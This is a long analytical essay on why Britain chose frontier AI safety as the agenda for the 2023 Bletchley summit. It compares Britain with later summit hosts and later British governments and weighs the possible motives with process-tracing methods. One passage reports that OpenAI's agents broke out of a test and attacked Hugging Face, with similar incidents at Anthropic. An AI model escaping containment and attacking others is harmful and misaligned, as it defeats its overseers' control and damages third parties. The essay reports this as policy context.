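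The silence about China in June does not prove that nobody had considered inviting it. Sunak announced the summit as he was about to ask for President Biden's support, and he may not have wanted to name a contentious invitee before consulting allies. In the same announcement, ministers said Cleverly would convene a briefing on AI in July at the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, so they were willing to discuss AI with China. But "like-minded" would have been an odd phrase to choose if they already meant to invite China, and in September they had to explain it away.

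### The quarrel over the invitation

Cleverly made his announcement just after the public learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act over alleged spying for China. The researcher said he was completely innocent, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. According to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*, Sunak complained to the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, about attempts to undermine British democracy, while a spokesperson insisted that Britain "must be in the room" with China.

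Foreign Secretary James Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded a leading AI nation. When reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman replied that it was authoritarian and a significant challenge, and that Britain would engage with it only when this served the British public, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023).

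Some Conservatives objected to inviting China. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak" (HuffPost UK), and by late October he was accusing the government of a stance that "smells of appeasement" (The Independent). A week before the summit, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing regarded AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person expected it to keep to anything agreed at the summit (HuffPost UK, *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*).

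Sunak answered his critics in his Royal Society speech, saying that a serious strategy for AI meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". He had little to gain at home from inviting China, so he must have thought its presence worth a quarrel with his own party. Even then, he could not be sure China would attend. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, said that China had accepted but that ministers would wait to see who turned up (LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*).

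### What the allies thought

Japan's objection is the best documented, although it became public through unnamed sources. Japan held the G7 presidency that year and was leading the group's work on AI. Nikkei reported that Japanese officials thought it too early to include China before the G7 had reached its own consensus. It also reported alternative proposals for separate meetings, one of them limited to G7 leaders.

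The American view is harder to establish. In an editorial, the state newspaper China Daily blamed Washington for the British government's cautious wording that China would attend "in some capacity", and called it ludicrous for a leading AI country to wait outside while others took decisions. The newspaper has an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but the US government did tighten its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China on 17 October, and its general policy was to coordinate on AI with a small group of allies. But it sent its vice president and commerce secretary to a summit that it knew China might attend, so it at least tolerated the invitation, whatever it said in private.

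Specialists in AI risk also disagreed about inviting China. In GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a group of experts weighed the arguments for and against. They saw a reason to talk early, because Chinese policy on advanced AI was still open to change but might soon become fixed. But with Chinese officials in the room, other guests might be less enthusiastic, the meeting might become more quarrelsome, and people might speak less freely about some subjects. The group thought smaller side meetings could reduce these problems, and Britain ended up doing something similar.

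### What China did at Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China and shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, at the opening session. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that Wu said all nations had the right to develop and use AI, and that he defended the open release of models. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, thought the remark about rights alluded to American chip restrictions. China signed the Declaration the same day.

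On the second day, Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants, and Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China, he did not answer directly but said he had achieved the outcome he wanted. The next day the Chinese ministry announced that Wu had attended, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not*. Dowden had said on the Wednesday that it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions. Protocol may also have played a part, as Wu was junior to the others present. China did not back the second day's arrangement on testing, and its ministry declined to tell Reuters why.

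The British government did not act as if it wanted a reputation as a bridge between the United States and China. It left the Chinese minister out of the photograph with Kamala Harris. It also declined to confirm that he was present, perhaps to avoid another argument with its own MPs or its allies. But Sunak did publicise China's signature, naming China and the United States among the signatories in his closing speech. He said that those who had opposed inviting China, or had doubted that it would agree to anything, "were wrong".

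### Washington and Beijing, or Washington and Brussels?

Commentators also placed Britain between the United States and the European Union, allies that differed over how far to regulate AI by law. Acting as a bridge between them would have meant looking for rules that companies could follow on both sides of the Atlantic.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* describes British policy as less cautious than the EU's and more willing to address risks than America's. That puts Britain somewhere between the two, but it doesn't mean Britain was bringing them closer together. The niche argument, which PoliticsHome also reported, suggests that Britain was avoiding the transatlantic debate over regulation rather than trying to settle it.

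Ministers did not call Britain a bridge or a mediator in the June announcement, nor did Sunak in his speeches of 26 October and 2 November. In June they presented Britain as America's partner and boasted that leaving the EU let it act faster, a claim unlikely to appeal to Brussels. By the autumn they claimed to be bringing the leading AI powers together, which was the closest they came to describing Britain as a bridge. The word "mediator" comes from Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, which asked whether Britain could mediate between China's AI expertise and other countries' concerns.

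Britain would have made an unconvincing mediator. As Chatham House pointed out, the government had called China an "epoch-defining" challenge, kept China's Huawei out of its 5G network, and joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide wave of attacks in 2021. A mediator does not have to be neutral, but both sides have to believe it can get them something from the other.

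### What agenda would a bridge-builder pick?

Robert Trager, who worked on international governance at Oxford and at GovAI, told Henshall that the United States and China could cooperate on narrow common interests without improving their overall relations. His example was the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War. Frontier AI safety is also a narrow common interest.

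Most of the obvious alternative topics would have divided the United States and China. A summit on trade would have turned into a dispute about chips. Military AI includes the weapons each country is building for a possible war with the other, and the UK government noted in its chair's summary that the topic was not the main subject on either day. A summit on human rights would have raised the subject of Chinese surveillance. A brief mention was manageable, though, since China signed the Declaration despite its paragraph on human rights and other present harms.

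The drafting of that text also supports the bridging motive. In mid-October Britain sent attendees a draft that described AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023). The version China signed kept the reference to catastrophic harm and both fields, so Beijing was evidently willing to accept the most alarming part of the agenda. On 26 October several Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, also co-signed a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that Chinese officials had cleared the paper in advance, either because they shared the scientists' concern or because a conversation about safety would give China time to catch up.

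The United States and China could have discussed subjects other than frontier safety, and Beijing would probably have preferred to. In October Xi Jinping had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for cooperation and opposed "unilateral coercive measures", apparently meaning the American chip controls. Wu's speech at Bletchley was also about access. A summit on AI for health and farming in poorer countries would have suited China, and the United States could hardly have objected, since it was a partner in the £80 million programme for Africa that Britain announced at Bletchley.

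The testing arrangement fits the bridging motive least well. A government that checks whether a model can help with a cyber attack learns things it would not want a rival to know. So the parties to the testing statement planned to work with governments that had "aligned interests", which left China out of one of the summit's most important results. If Britain had mainly wanted to connect Washington and Beijing, it would have built the summit around the scientific report, which all the countries attending supported.

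### Which came first, the subject or the guest?

Ministers always gave the risks of AI as the reason for including China. Cleverly said Britain needed China there because of the risks, and Sunak said a serious strategy needed China too. PoliticsHome reported that Matt Clifford, writing in The House magazine before the summit, called for a "truly global conversation" that included countries with which Britain had "profound differences". None of them said Britain had chosen to focus on these risks because China would be willing to discuss them. Their reasoning is also what one would expect from people simply worried about AI, because a safety agreement without one of the two leading AI countries would leave much of the danger in place.

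They might not have admitted to the opposite reasoning, and the dates leave some room for it. Ministers chose safety in June but were still narrowing the subject over the summer. By 24 August, in a release that Bletchley Park posted, the government was advertising talks on safety "at the frontier of AI technology". If Nikkei's sources were right, it already wanted China to come by then. After Cleverly had confirmed the invitation, the government published its final exclusions, which removed most of what Western governments criticise in Chinese AI policy. I think it quite likely that the prospect of a Chinese delegation was one more reason to keep the agenda narrow, but it cannot explain why the summit was about safety in the first place.

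Britain could also have wanted China at the summit simply for the prestige of convening major powers, without trying to reconcile China and the United States. Several G7 leaders had decided to stay away, and Chatham House thought a Chinese delegation would help Britain assert itself in AI governance. Experts told The National (2023) that the summit's real achievement was getting the United States and China to join the same conversation.

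### Washington and Beijing since 2023

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, without Britain. Bletchley may have made that easier by letting both sides practise discussing AI in public, but they had been preparing the leaders' meeting separately from the summit.

The later summits did not make Britain a bridge either. In Seoul in May 2024, leaders from the same governments that had joined the testing arrangement at Bletchley issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), again without China. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the joint statement, but the United States and Britain refused to.

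By 2026 the two powers were dealing with each other directly. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports that before President Trump's meeting with Xi in May, Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that AI went beyond ordinary trade disputes and proposed a system of global governance that China could join. Trade also remained an issue. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai describes how Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, boarded the president's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska, which some observers took as a signal to Beijing about chips.

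On 25 September 2026, after another summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and the next exchange is due by November. The two rivals are therefore willing to discuss the danger of advanced AI, as a bridge-builder in 2023 might have hoped. Britain is not part of the dialogue and does not appear to have helped arrange it.

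## What agendas did other hosts and later British governments choose?

South Korea, France and India have held AI summits since Bletchley for reasons much like Britain's. All three wanted prestige, business for their technology industries and a place of their own among larger powers. Yet each summit's agenda gave less space to severe risks than the one before, which suggests that such motives are not enough to produce a frontier-safety agenda.

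| Summit | Main themes | Place of frontier safety | Investment announced | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | One of three themes, but most of the firm results | No large package | A declaration by ten countries and the EU; a ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | Part of one theme in five | Nearly €110 billion for France; a €200 billion EU initiative | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI by nearly 60 countries |
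| Delhi, February 2026 | People, planet, progress | Part of one working group in seven | $50 billion from Microsoft for lower-income countries by 2030 | A voluntary declaration by more than 80 countries |

### Seoul, May 2024

On the first day at Bletchley, ministers used the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) to announce the next two hosts. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired the leaders' session online on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in Seoul the next day.

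At the Seoul summit, leaders called for AI that was safe, innovative and inclusive. In a separate statement, ministers supported developing low-power chips because they expected AI to use a lot of electricity. South Korea is one of the world's largest chip makers, and the chairman of Samsung attended.

Even so, the firmest results concerned severe risks. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. South Korea's science minister said his country would open its own safety institute that year.

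Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, and both governments treated it as a sequel to Bletchley, so it is weak evidence that a middle-sized country seeking influence will choose frontier safety. South Korea's interest in chips and its talk of inclusion are probably a better guide to what it would have chosen alone.

### Paris, February 2025

France had all the motives that commentators found in Britain. President Macron wanted AI companies to build in France, and he wanted Europe to have its own influence alongside the United States and China. He invited Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, to co-chair France's summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley.

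The French called their meeting the AI Action Summit and concentrated on innovation and economic opportunity. The risks they discussed were mainly AI's effects on jobs and the environment. The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley came out two weeks beforehand, and the organisers put it under the theme of trust. Macron told investors that French nuclear power stations could supply their data centres. He said Europe was "too slow" and asked the EU to simplify its rules.

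Macron used his AI summit to raise money for AI, which Sunak did not do at Bletchley. Private investors pledged about three times as much to French AI as Sunak announced for all industries at his investment summit in November 2023. The United Arab Emirates was to provide €30 billion to €50 billion of the French pledges for one data centre campus.

The final statement covered access for poorer countries, market concentration, jobs and energy use. It mentioned safety as one of several qualities AI should have, along with openness and transparency. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Trade unions and campaigners had used the same words about Bletchley for the opposite reason.

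### Delhi, February 2026

Modi wanted India to be recognised as an AI power after a difficult year in foreign policy. His government presented the AI Impact Summit as the first in the series held in the Global South. It set up seven working groups on subjects such as economic growth, science and wider access to computing power. One dealt with "safe and trusted AI".

The summit was partly a trade fair, where more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries showed products for health care, farming and education. Modi's government announced that it would add over 20,000 specialised chips to the 38,000 it already offered to Indian researchers and companies. Delegations came from more than 100 countries, including over 20 heads of state or government, so Modi got the attention he wanted without making frontier safety prominent.

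India could also claim a middle position because it has ties with Washington but speaks for poorer countries that resent depending on American or Chinese technology. It used that position to argue for access to AI. The United States and China both endorsed the final declaration, which suggests that a host can get the two rivals to agree on a broad text about development as well as a narrow one about catastrophic risks.

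### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland is in some ways the best test, because it is neutral and has long hosted rival powers. President Guy Parmelin made the usual case for Switzerland when he offered to host the next summit, calling Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Geneva will host the summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with AI for Good, the United Nations' annual event on useful applications of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The Swiss priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Their motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and they expect to spend about 6 million Swiss francs, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.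 They have appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to carry out the plan.

Safety has a larger place in the Swiss plans than it had in Delhi, and the Swiss may still expand it. But Switzerland, whose main asset is its reputation as a meeting place, has started with a balanced agenda. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Switzerland's, in 2028.

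### How good a test are the later hosts?

Later hosts had a reason to avoid frontier safety that Britain did not have in 2023, because a second summit on the subject would have looked like a copy. France, for example, would have gained little credit for repeating a British idea. The niche argument, that Britain chose safety because no other country had claimed it, therefore fits the later record quite well. The comparison counts against the simpler claim that wanting prestige and investment is enough to produce a safety agenda.

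However, the later hosts did not look for unclaimed subjects either. Growth, jobs and access for poorer countries were already among the most widely discussed subjects in AI policy, and Switzerland has placed its summit next to a United Nations event that has covered similar subjects since 2017. If governments seeking prestige usually needed a subject of their own, we would expect France, India and Switzerland to have looked harder for one. They seem to have thought a large meeting on a popular subject would be enough.

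The American position also changed when Donald Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025. In Paris, Trump's vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States later declined to support the second edition of the scientific report. A host that wanted senior Americans to come in 2025 or 2026 had good reason to talk about opportunity. This may help explain the agenda in Delhi, but it explains the one in Paris less well, because the French had settled their summit's name and themes in 2024, while Biden was still president.

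The other hosts chose subjects that suited them: chips for South Korea, nuclear-powered data centres for France and development for India. Three hosts, one of whom shared the work with Britain, are too few to establish a rule, but the connection between national interest and agenda is easy to see in each case. It is harder to see in Britain's case, because most of Britain's public capacity in frontier safety dates from 2023, the year of the summit.

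### British policy under Starmer

Comparing Britain under different governments avoids some of these difficulties. After Labour won the election of July 2024, Britain still wanted investment in AI and influence after Brexit. If anything, the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, put more weight on growth than Sunak had.

Labour had also promised more on safety than Sunak. In its manifesto, the party pledged binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year later it had not introduced a bill, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributed the delay to "competing priorities".

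The government's main statement on AI was instead the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, a list of 50 recommendations for making Britain richer through AI. Ministers accepted all of them. They planned to increase public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030, create zones where companies could build data centres more quickly, and use AI widely in public services. Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for Bletchley, wrote the plan. He recommended that the government continue to support AISI, but most of the plan would have fitted the growth agenda that ministers had in March 2023. Starmer's ministers had asked him for a plan for growth, so he need not have changed his mind about severe risks.

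In Paris the following month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement. The British government said the text did not go far enough in defining how countries should govern AI or in dealing with national security. If that was the real reason, Britain thought the Paris agenda too weak on safety. But refusing on the same day as Vance also kept Britain close to the new American administration, and the government's explanation is too short to tell which consideration mattered more.

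A few days later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks and commit crimes, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name suited the American government, which disliked talk of AI safety. The institute continued its work on dangerous capabilities, and most of the work ministers dropped concerned present harms.

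That September, Kyle openly used national interest to argue for economic growth. In *Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025*, he compared AI with the Cold War contest over microchips and predicted that countries which used it "in their national interest" would become economic superpowers by investing in skills and hardware.

Safety work continued as a smaller, more technical programme. In July 2025 AISI started the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its backers included Canada's safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In December the institute published its first report on trends in frontier AI. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the report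 found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier, but that AISI's testers now needed several hours, rather than minutes, to get around the newest safeguards. Ministers presented both projects partly as ways to promote growth and improve public services.

Under Starmer, much the same national interests produced a growth agenda, with frontier safety as a specialist activity within it. The comparison is imperfect because a different party was in power and US policy had changed, but it suggests that those interests are compatible with more than one agenda.

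### AISI as a source of influence

AISI's work for Britain since 2023 is the best evidence on the other side. In April 2024 it agreed with its new American counterpart to develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise on a public model and consider exchanging staff, according to IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Leading AI companies also let AISI examine models before release under voluntary agreements. In 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the public, and later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

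Few governments can test frontier AI models as AISI does. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the American counterpart's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. Britain has little hope of matching American companies in building frontier models, but it has become one of the places where those companies bring them for testing. This gives British ministers information that most of their colleagues abroad lack, and gives other governments a reason to consult them. Even if AISI had been proposed in 2023 purely to increase British influence, it could reasonably be judged a success.

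But this influence depends on decisions in Washington and California. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told MPs that it had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, although he said it was still testing other leading models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month.

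On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so the interruption may have been smaller than the headlines implied.

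### Burnham's return to frontier safety

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July 2026, has made frontier AI safety a priority of British diplomacy again. At the United Nations in September, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could help countries agree on a single set of principles for frontier AI. He cited its alliance with America and its ties to the EU (The Journal, *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety*, 2026). Sunak never presented Britain so openly as a broker.

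Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. In 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he proposed four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
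- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

Burnham's plans complicate the comparison between hosts, because Britain has now twice chosen frontier safety for a summit of its own, while France and India, with similar ambitions, chose other subjects. This may mean that frontier safety suits British interests after all. It certainly suits them better than it did in 2023, because Britain now has an institute with staff, test results and contacts that few other governments can offer. The extra £120 million for AISI in the October budget, reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, will add to that advantage. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor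 unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the chancellor, John Healey, said the government's approach to AI "defends our national interest", and he announced money for chip design and British AI companies as well as for safety.

Yet the news about AI changed more than British interests did between Starmer's last months and Burnham's first. That summer OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. In November AISI's directors told Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times. Two days before he spoke to MPs about the danger, Burnham had phone calls with Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had both met Sunak in May 2023.

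This looks much like the spring of 2023, when a government with steady interests turned to safety after a series of alarming statements. But some of the warnings now come from a government institute. The dangers were also more visible in 2026, and leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures before Burnham spoke at the UN. A focus on safety was less likely to please Washington than it had been under Biden. Trump has called concerns about AI a "hoax" and dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

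Burnham has been more cautious at home, and Britain still has no general AI law. In September, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that his government had rejected a "kill switch" for AI models, and described a backbench bill to prohibit superintelligence as unlikely to get far. In October ministers said they would amend a cyber security bill to cover serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers".

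### Why a later benefit does not prove an earlier motive

The influence Britain gained from AISI's success does not show that the government chose frontier safety for that reason. Its motive depends on what ministers expected in 2023, and they could not have known how AISI would turn out. AISI relied on companies' voluntary promises and could easily have become a small office that read the companies' own safety reports.

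We also cannot tell from AISI's survival to 2026 whether Sunak set it up out of fear of AI or to gain influence, because governments tend to keep programmes that prove useful and close those that don't, whatever their original purpose. Even if Sunak had acted only out of fear, Starmer's ministers, who cared more about growth and security, would still have kept AISI once they saw that American companies and officials took it seriously.

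AISI's renaming supports this reading. Ministers dropped the parts of its work that no longer suited them and justified the rest on new grounds of security. They would have had less need for a new justification if the institute had been set up for its value to Britain.

The government could foresee some benefits, however. Sunak publicised the promise of early access to models in June 2023, and ministers presented AISI that autumn as a way to strengthen British leadership. These statements are much better evidence of motive than anything AISI achieved afterwards, because they show what the government hoped for at the time. But both came after the government had started to shift its focus towards safety.

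## How much of the agenda can the national-interest motives account for?

Much of the evidence from 2023 fits both explanations. When Sunak met three AI executives in May, for example, he may have been listening to a warning, courting investors, or both. Nobody can rerun 2023 without the warnings to see what would have changed. Historians and political scientists often have this difficulty with single events, and their methods for weighing such evidence still require judgement.

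### Evidence an explanation needs, and evidence only it would produce

Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* (2015) defines the method as using evidence from within a case to draw conclusions about what caused it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two of its tests. In a hoop test, the researcher looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. Failing the test casts serious doubt on the explanation, but passing supports it only slightly, since the evidence might exist even if the explanation were false. In a smoking-gun test, the researcher looks for evidence that would be very unlikely unless the explanation were true. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, while failing to find it does little to weaken it.

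Bennett illustrates both tests with Nina Tannenwald's research on why American leaders did not use nuclear weapons after 1945. One explanation is that a taboo held them back. If so, someone should at least have raised moral objections when they discussed using the weapons. Bennett assumes a 90% chance of finding such objections if the taboo explains a decision and 70% if it does not. If he starts out 40% confident in the taboo explanation, passing this hoop test raises his confidence only to 46%, while failing it would cut it to 18%. For a smoking gun, he looks for supporters of nuclear use complaining that the taboo constrained them. He assumes a 20% chance of finding such complaints if the taboo explanation is true and 5% if it is false, so finding them raises his confidence from 40% to 73%.

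If safety advocates shaped the Bletchley agenda, they must have reached ministers, in person or through the press, before 7 June 2023, when the government announced a summit on AI safety. They had done so by 24 May, when the executives discussed "existential threats" with Sunak. But a prime minister who only wanted their investment would have met them too, so the timing adds little support for the claim that they influenced the agenda.

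Decisive evidence for the national-interest explanation would be a memo from that spring showing that officials picked safety because no other government had claimed it. Nobody has published such a memo, but that does not show that none exists, because governments usually keep such papers closed for many years.

The evidence that comes closest to proving safety influence is Sunak's 2026 account, in which the executives described the risks to him and he told his staff the next day that they had to do something. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend treating such testimony as evidence that a particular person said something, and asking how likely he would be to say it under each explanation. Sunak would probably tell this story if it were true, but he might also tell it if he had mainly wanted prestige, since it flatters both him and the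 companies. His account therefore supports safety influence, but not strongly enough to settle the question.

### The agenda as evidence

Ministers chose safety after advocates warned them, but this doesn't show that the warnings caused the choice, since ministers might have chosen it anyway. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, partly solves this problem by looking at the details of the outcome, because different causes tend to produce different details. For instance, if the recession of 2008 helped populist parties in Europe, those parties should have done best in the regions that suffered most.

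If national interest alone had shaped the Bletchley agenda, we would expect a subject the host could defend without embarrassment, and commitments that placed little burden on companies and required no new law. The commitments fit this well. The summit produced neither the pause nor the new regulators that the Future of Life Institute had demanded in its March letter. Of the measures that people worried about AI were asking for, ministers chose those that suited a government with no plans to legislate.

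The national-interest motives explain the summit's subject less well. CSIS lists "rogue AI" among the four main categories of risk that delegates discussed. A government that only needed an unclaimed subject could have limited the summit to biological and cyber attacks, which sound like ordinary security problems. Loss of control was the advocates' particular concern, and Sunak later admitted worrying that it sounded like science fiction. A host that did not believe in this danger would have had little apparent reason to give it its own roundtable.

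Officials settled these details months after the June announcement. By then they had hired people who worried about loss of control, so the details are better evidence of who shaped the programme than of why ministers chose safety.

### Kingdon's policy windows

Both explanations can be partly right under the American political scientist John Kingdon's account of how governments take up new issues, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises. Kingdon distinguished three streams: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. The streams usually run separately. When they meet, a "policy window" opens briefly and a government can act. The window may be opened by an outside event, such as a crisis, or by "policy entrepreneurs", people who put time and effort into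 getting a proposal adopted.

In Britain, each stream had existed for years without the others. The House of Lords committee proposed a summit in 2018, when few people thought AI was an urgent problem, and ministers acknowledged the long-term risk in 2021 but did not propose a summit. By June 2023, chatbots and the warnings had made the problem seem urgent, the idea of a summit was available, and an unpopular prime minister wanted something to lead. Clifford and Hogarth, who moved between technology investment and government, fit the description of policy entrepreneurs.

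On this account, the national-interest motives belong to politics and safety influence belongs mainly to problems and proposals, so neither would have been enough on its own. Cheung (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, which is that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to people presenting AI as a threat to humanity.

However, Kingdon's account is easy to apply after the fact. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, considers its flexibility a weakness as well as the reason for its popularity, and complains that most scholars apply it superficially. Almost any new policy has a problem, a proposal and a motive behind it, so finding all three at Bletchley does not test the account. Nor does the account provide a way to measure how much each contributed. The timing also fits the account imperfectly,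 because the July paper and the industry body's definition, which gave officials their idea of the frontier, came out after ministers had announced the summit. In June the available proposal was little more than a meeting about serious risks.

### Advocates who offer a government what it wants

Suppose a man caught in the rain buys an umbrella from a stand that a shopkeeper has put by the door. His wish to stay dry and the shopkeeper's display both helped cause the purchase. Proving that he wanted to stay dry doesn't show that the display had no effect, because without it he might have bought a coat or waited in a café.

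Advocates can influence a government in the same way. In one account of the May meeting, the executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit. If they did, they influenced Sunak by offering him the leading role he already wanted. *From Turing to Tomorrow* records a similar argument in the later debate about frontier regulation. The most capable models need enormous computing power, so a government could regulate only a handful of them and leave most AI companies alone. That would appeal to ministers who in March had promised businesses light regulation.

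Evidence of self-interest is therefore not evidence against safety influence. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science, and that the same evidence can support different conclusions depending on how two explanations are related. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), a set of classroom exercises, describes rival explanations that contribute independently to an outcome, so confirming one does not test the other. National interest and safety influence are even harder to separate, because each may have depended on the other.

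The Institute for Government suspected that Sunak wanted a legacy, but also accepted that he meant what he said about the importance of AI.

Fairfield and Charman deal with causes that can coexist by defining the rival explanations so that only one can be true. They discuss presidents who broke their promises to protect domestic industry, perhaps to serve voters and perhaps to enrich themselves. A researcher can compare accounts in which one motive dominates, the other does, or both matter equally. For Bletchley, the simplest version compares an account based on the national-interest motives alone with one that combines those motives with safety influence.

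### An illustrative calculation

Suppose Britain was going to hold an AI summit in 2023. If only the national-interest motives shaped the agenda, frontier safety would have a 15% chance of being the subject, with growth, ethics, common rules and other agendas sharing the rest. With safety influence as well, the chance would be 60%. These percentages are assumptions for illustration.

Britain did choose frontier safety, which was four times as likely under the second account as under the first (60 divided by 15). Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, which are how likely the second account seemed relative to the first before considering the choice. If the two seemed equally likely, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the account that includes safety influence, a probability of 80%.

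The 80% is the probability that safety influence was at work, not the size of its effect. The effect in this example is 45 percentage points, the gap between 15% and 60%. The national-interest motives alone account for 15 of the 60 points, or a quarter.

If the niche argument is right and raises the first figure from 15% to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5, and even prior odds become a probability of only 60%. Safety influence then adds only 20 points, and the motives alone account for two-thirds of the second figure, 60%.

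The table shows these two cases and three variations.

| Assumption | Motives alone | With safety influence | Ratio | Probability of safety influence, from even odds | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 15% | 60% | 4 | 80% | 45 |
| Niche argument accepted | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 20 |
| First estimate, with 15 points of hindsight in each figure | 30% | 75% | 2.5 | 71% | 45 |
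| First estimate, but safety influence also makes a summit more likely | 7.5% | 48% | 6.4 | 86% | 40.5 |
| Niche argument accepted, and safety influence also makes a summit more likely | 20% | 48% | 2.4 | 71% | 28 |

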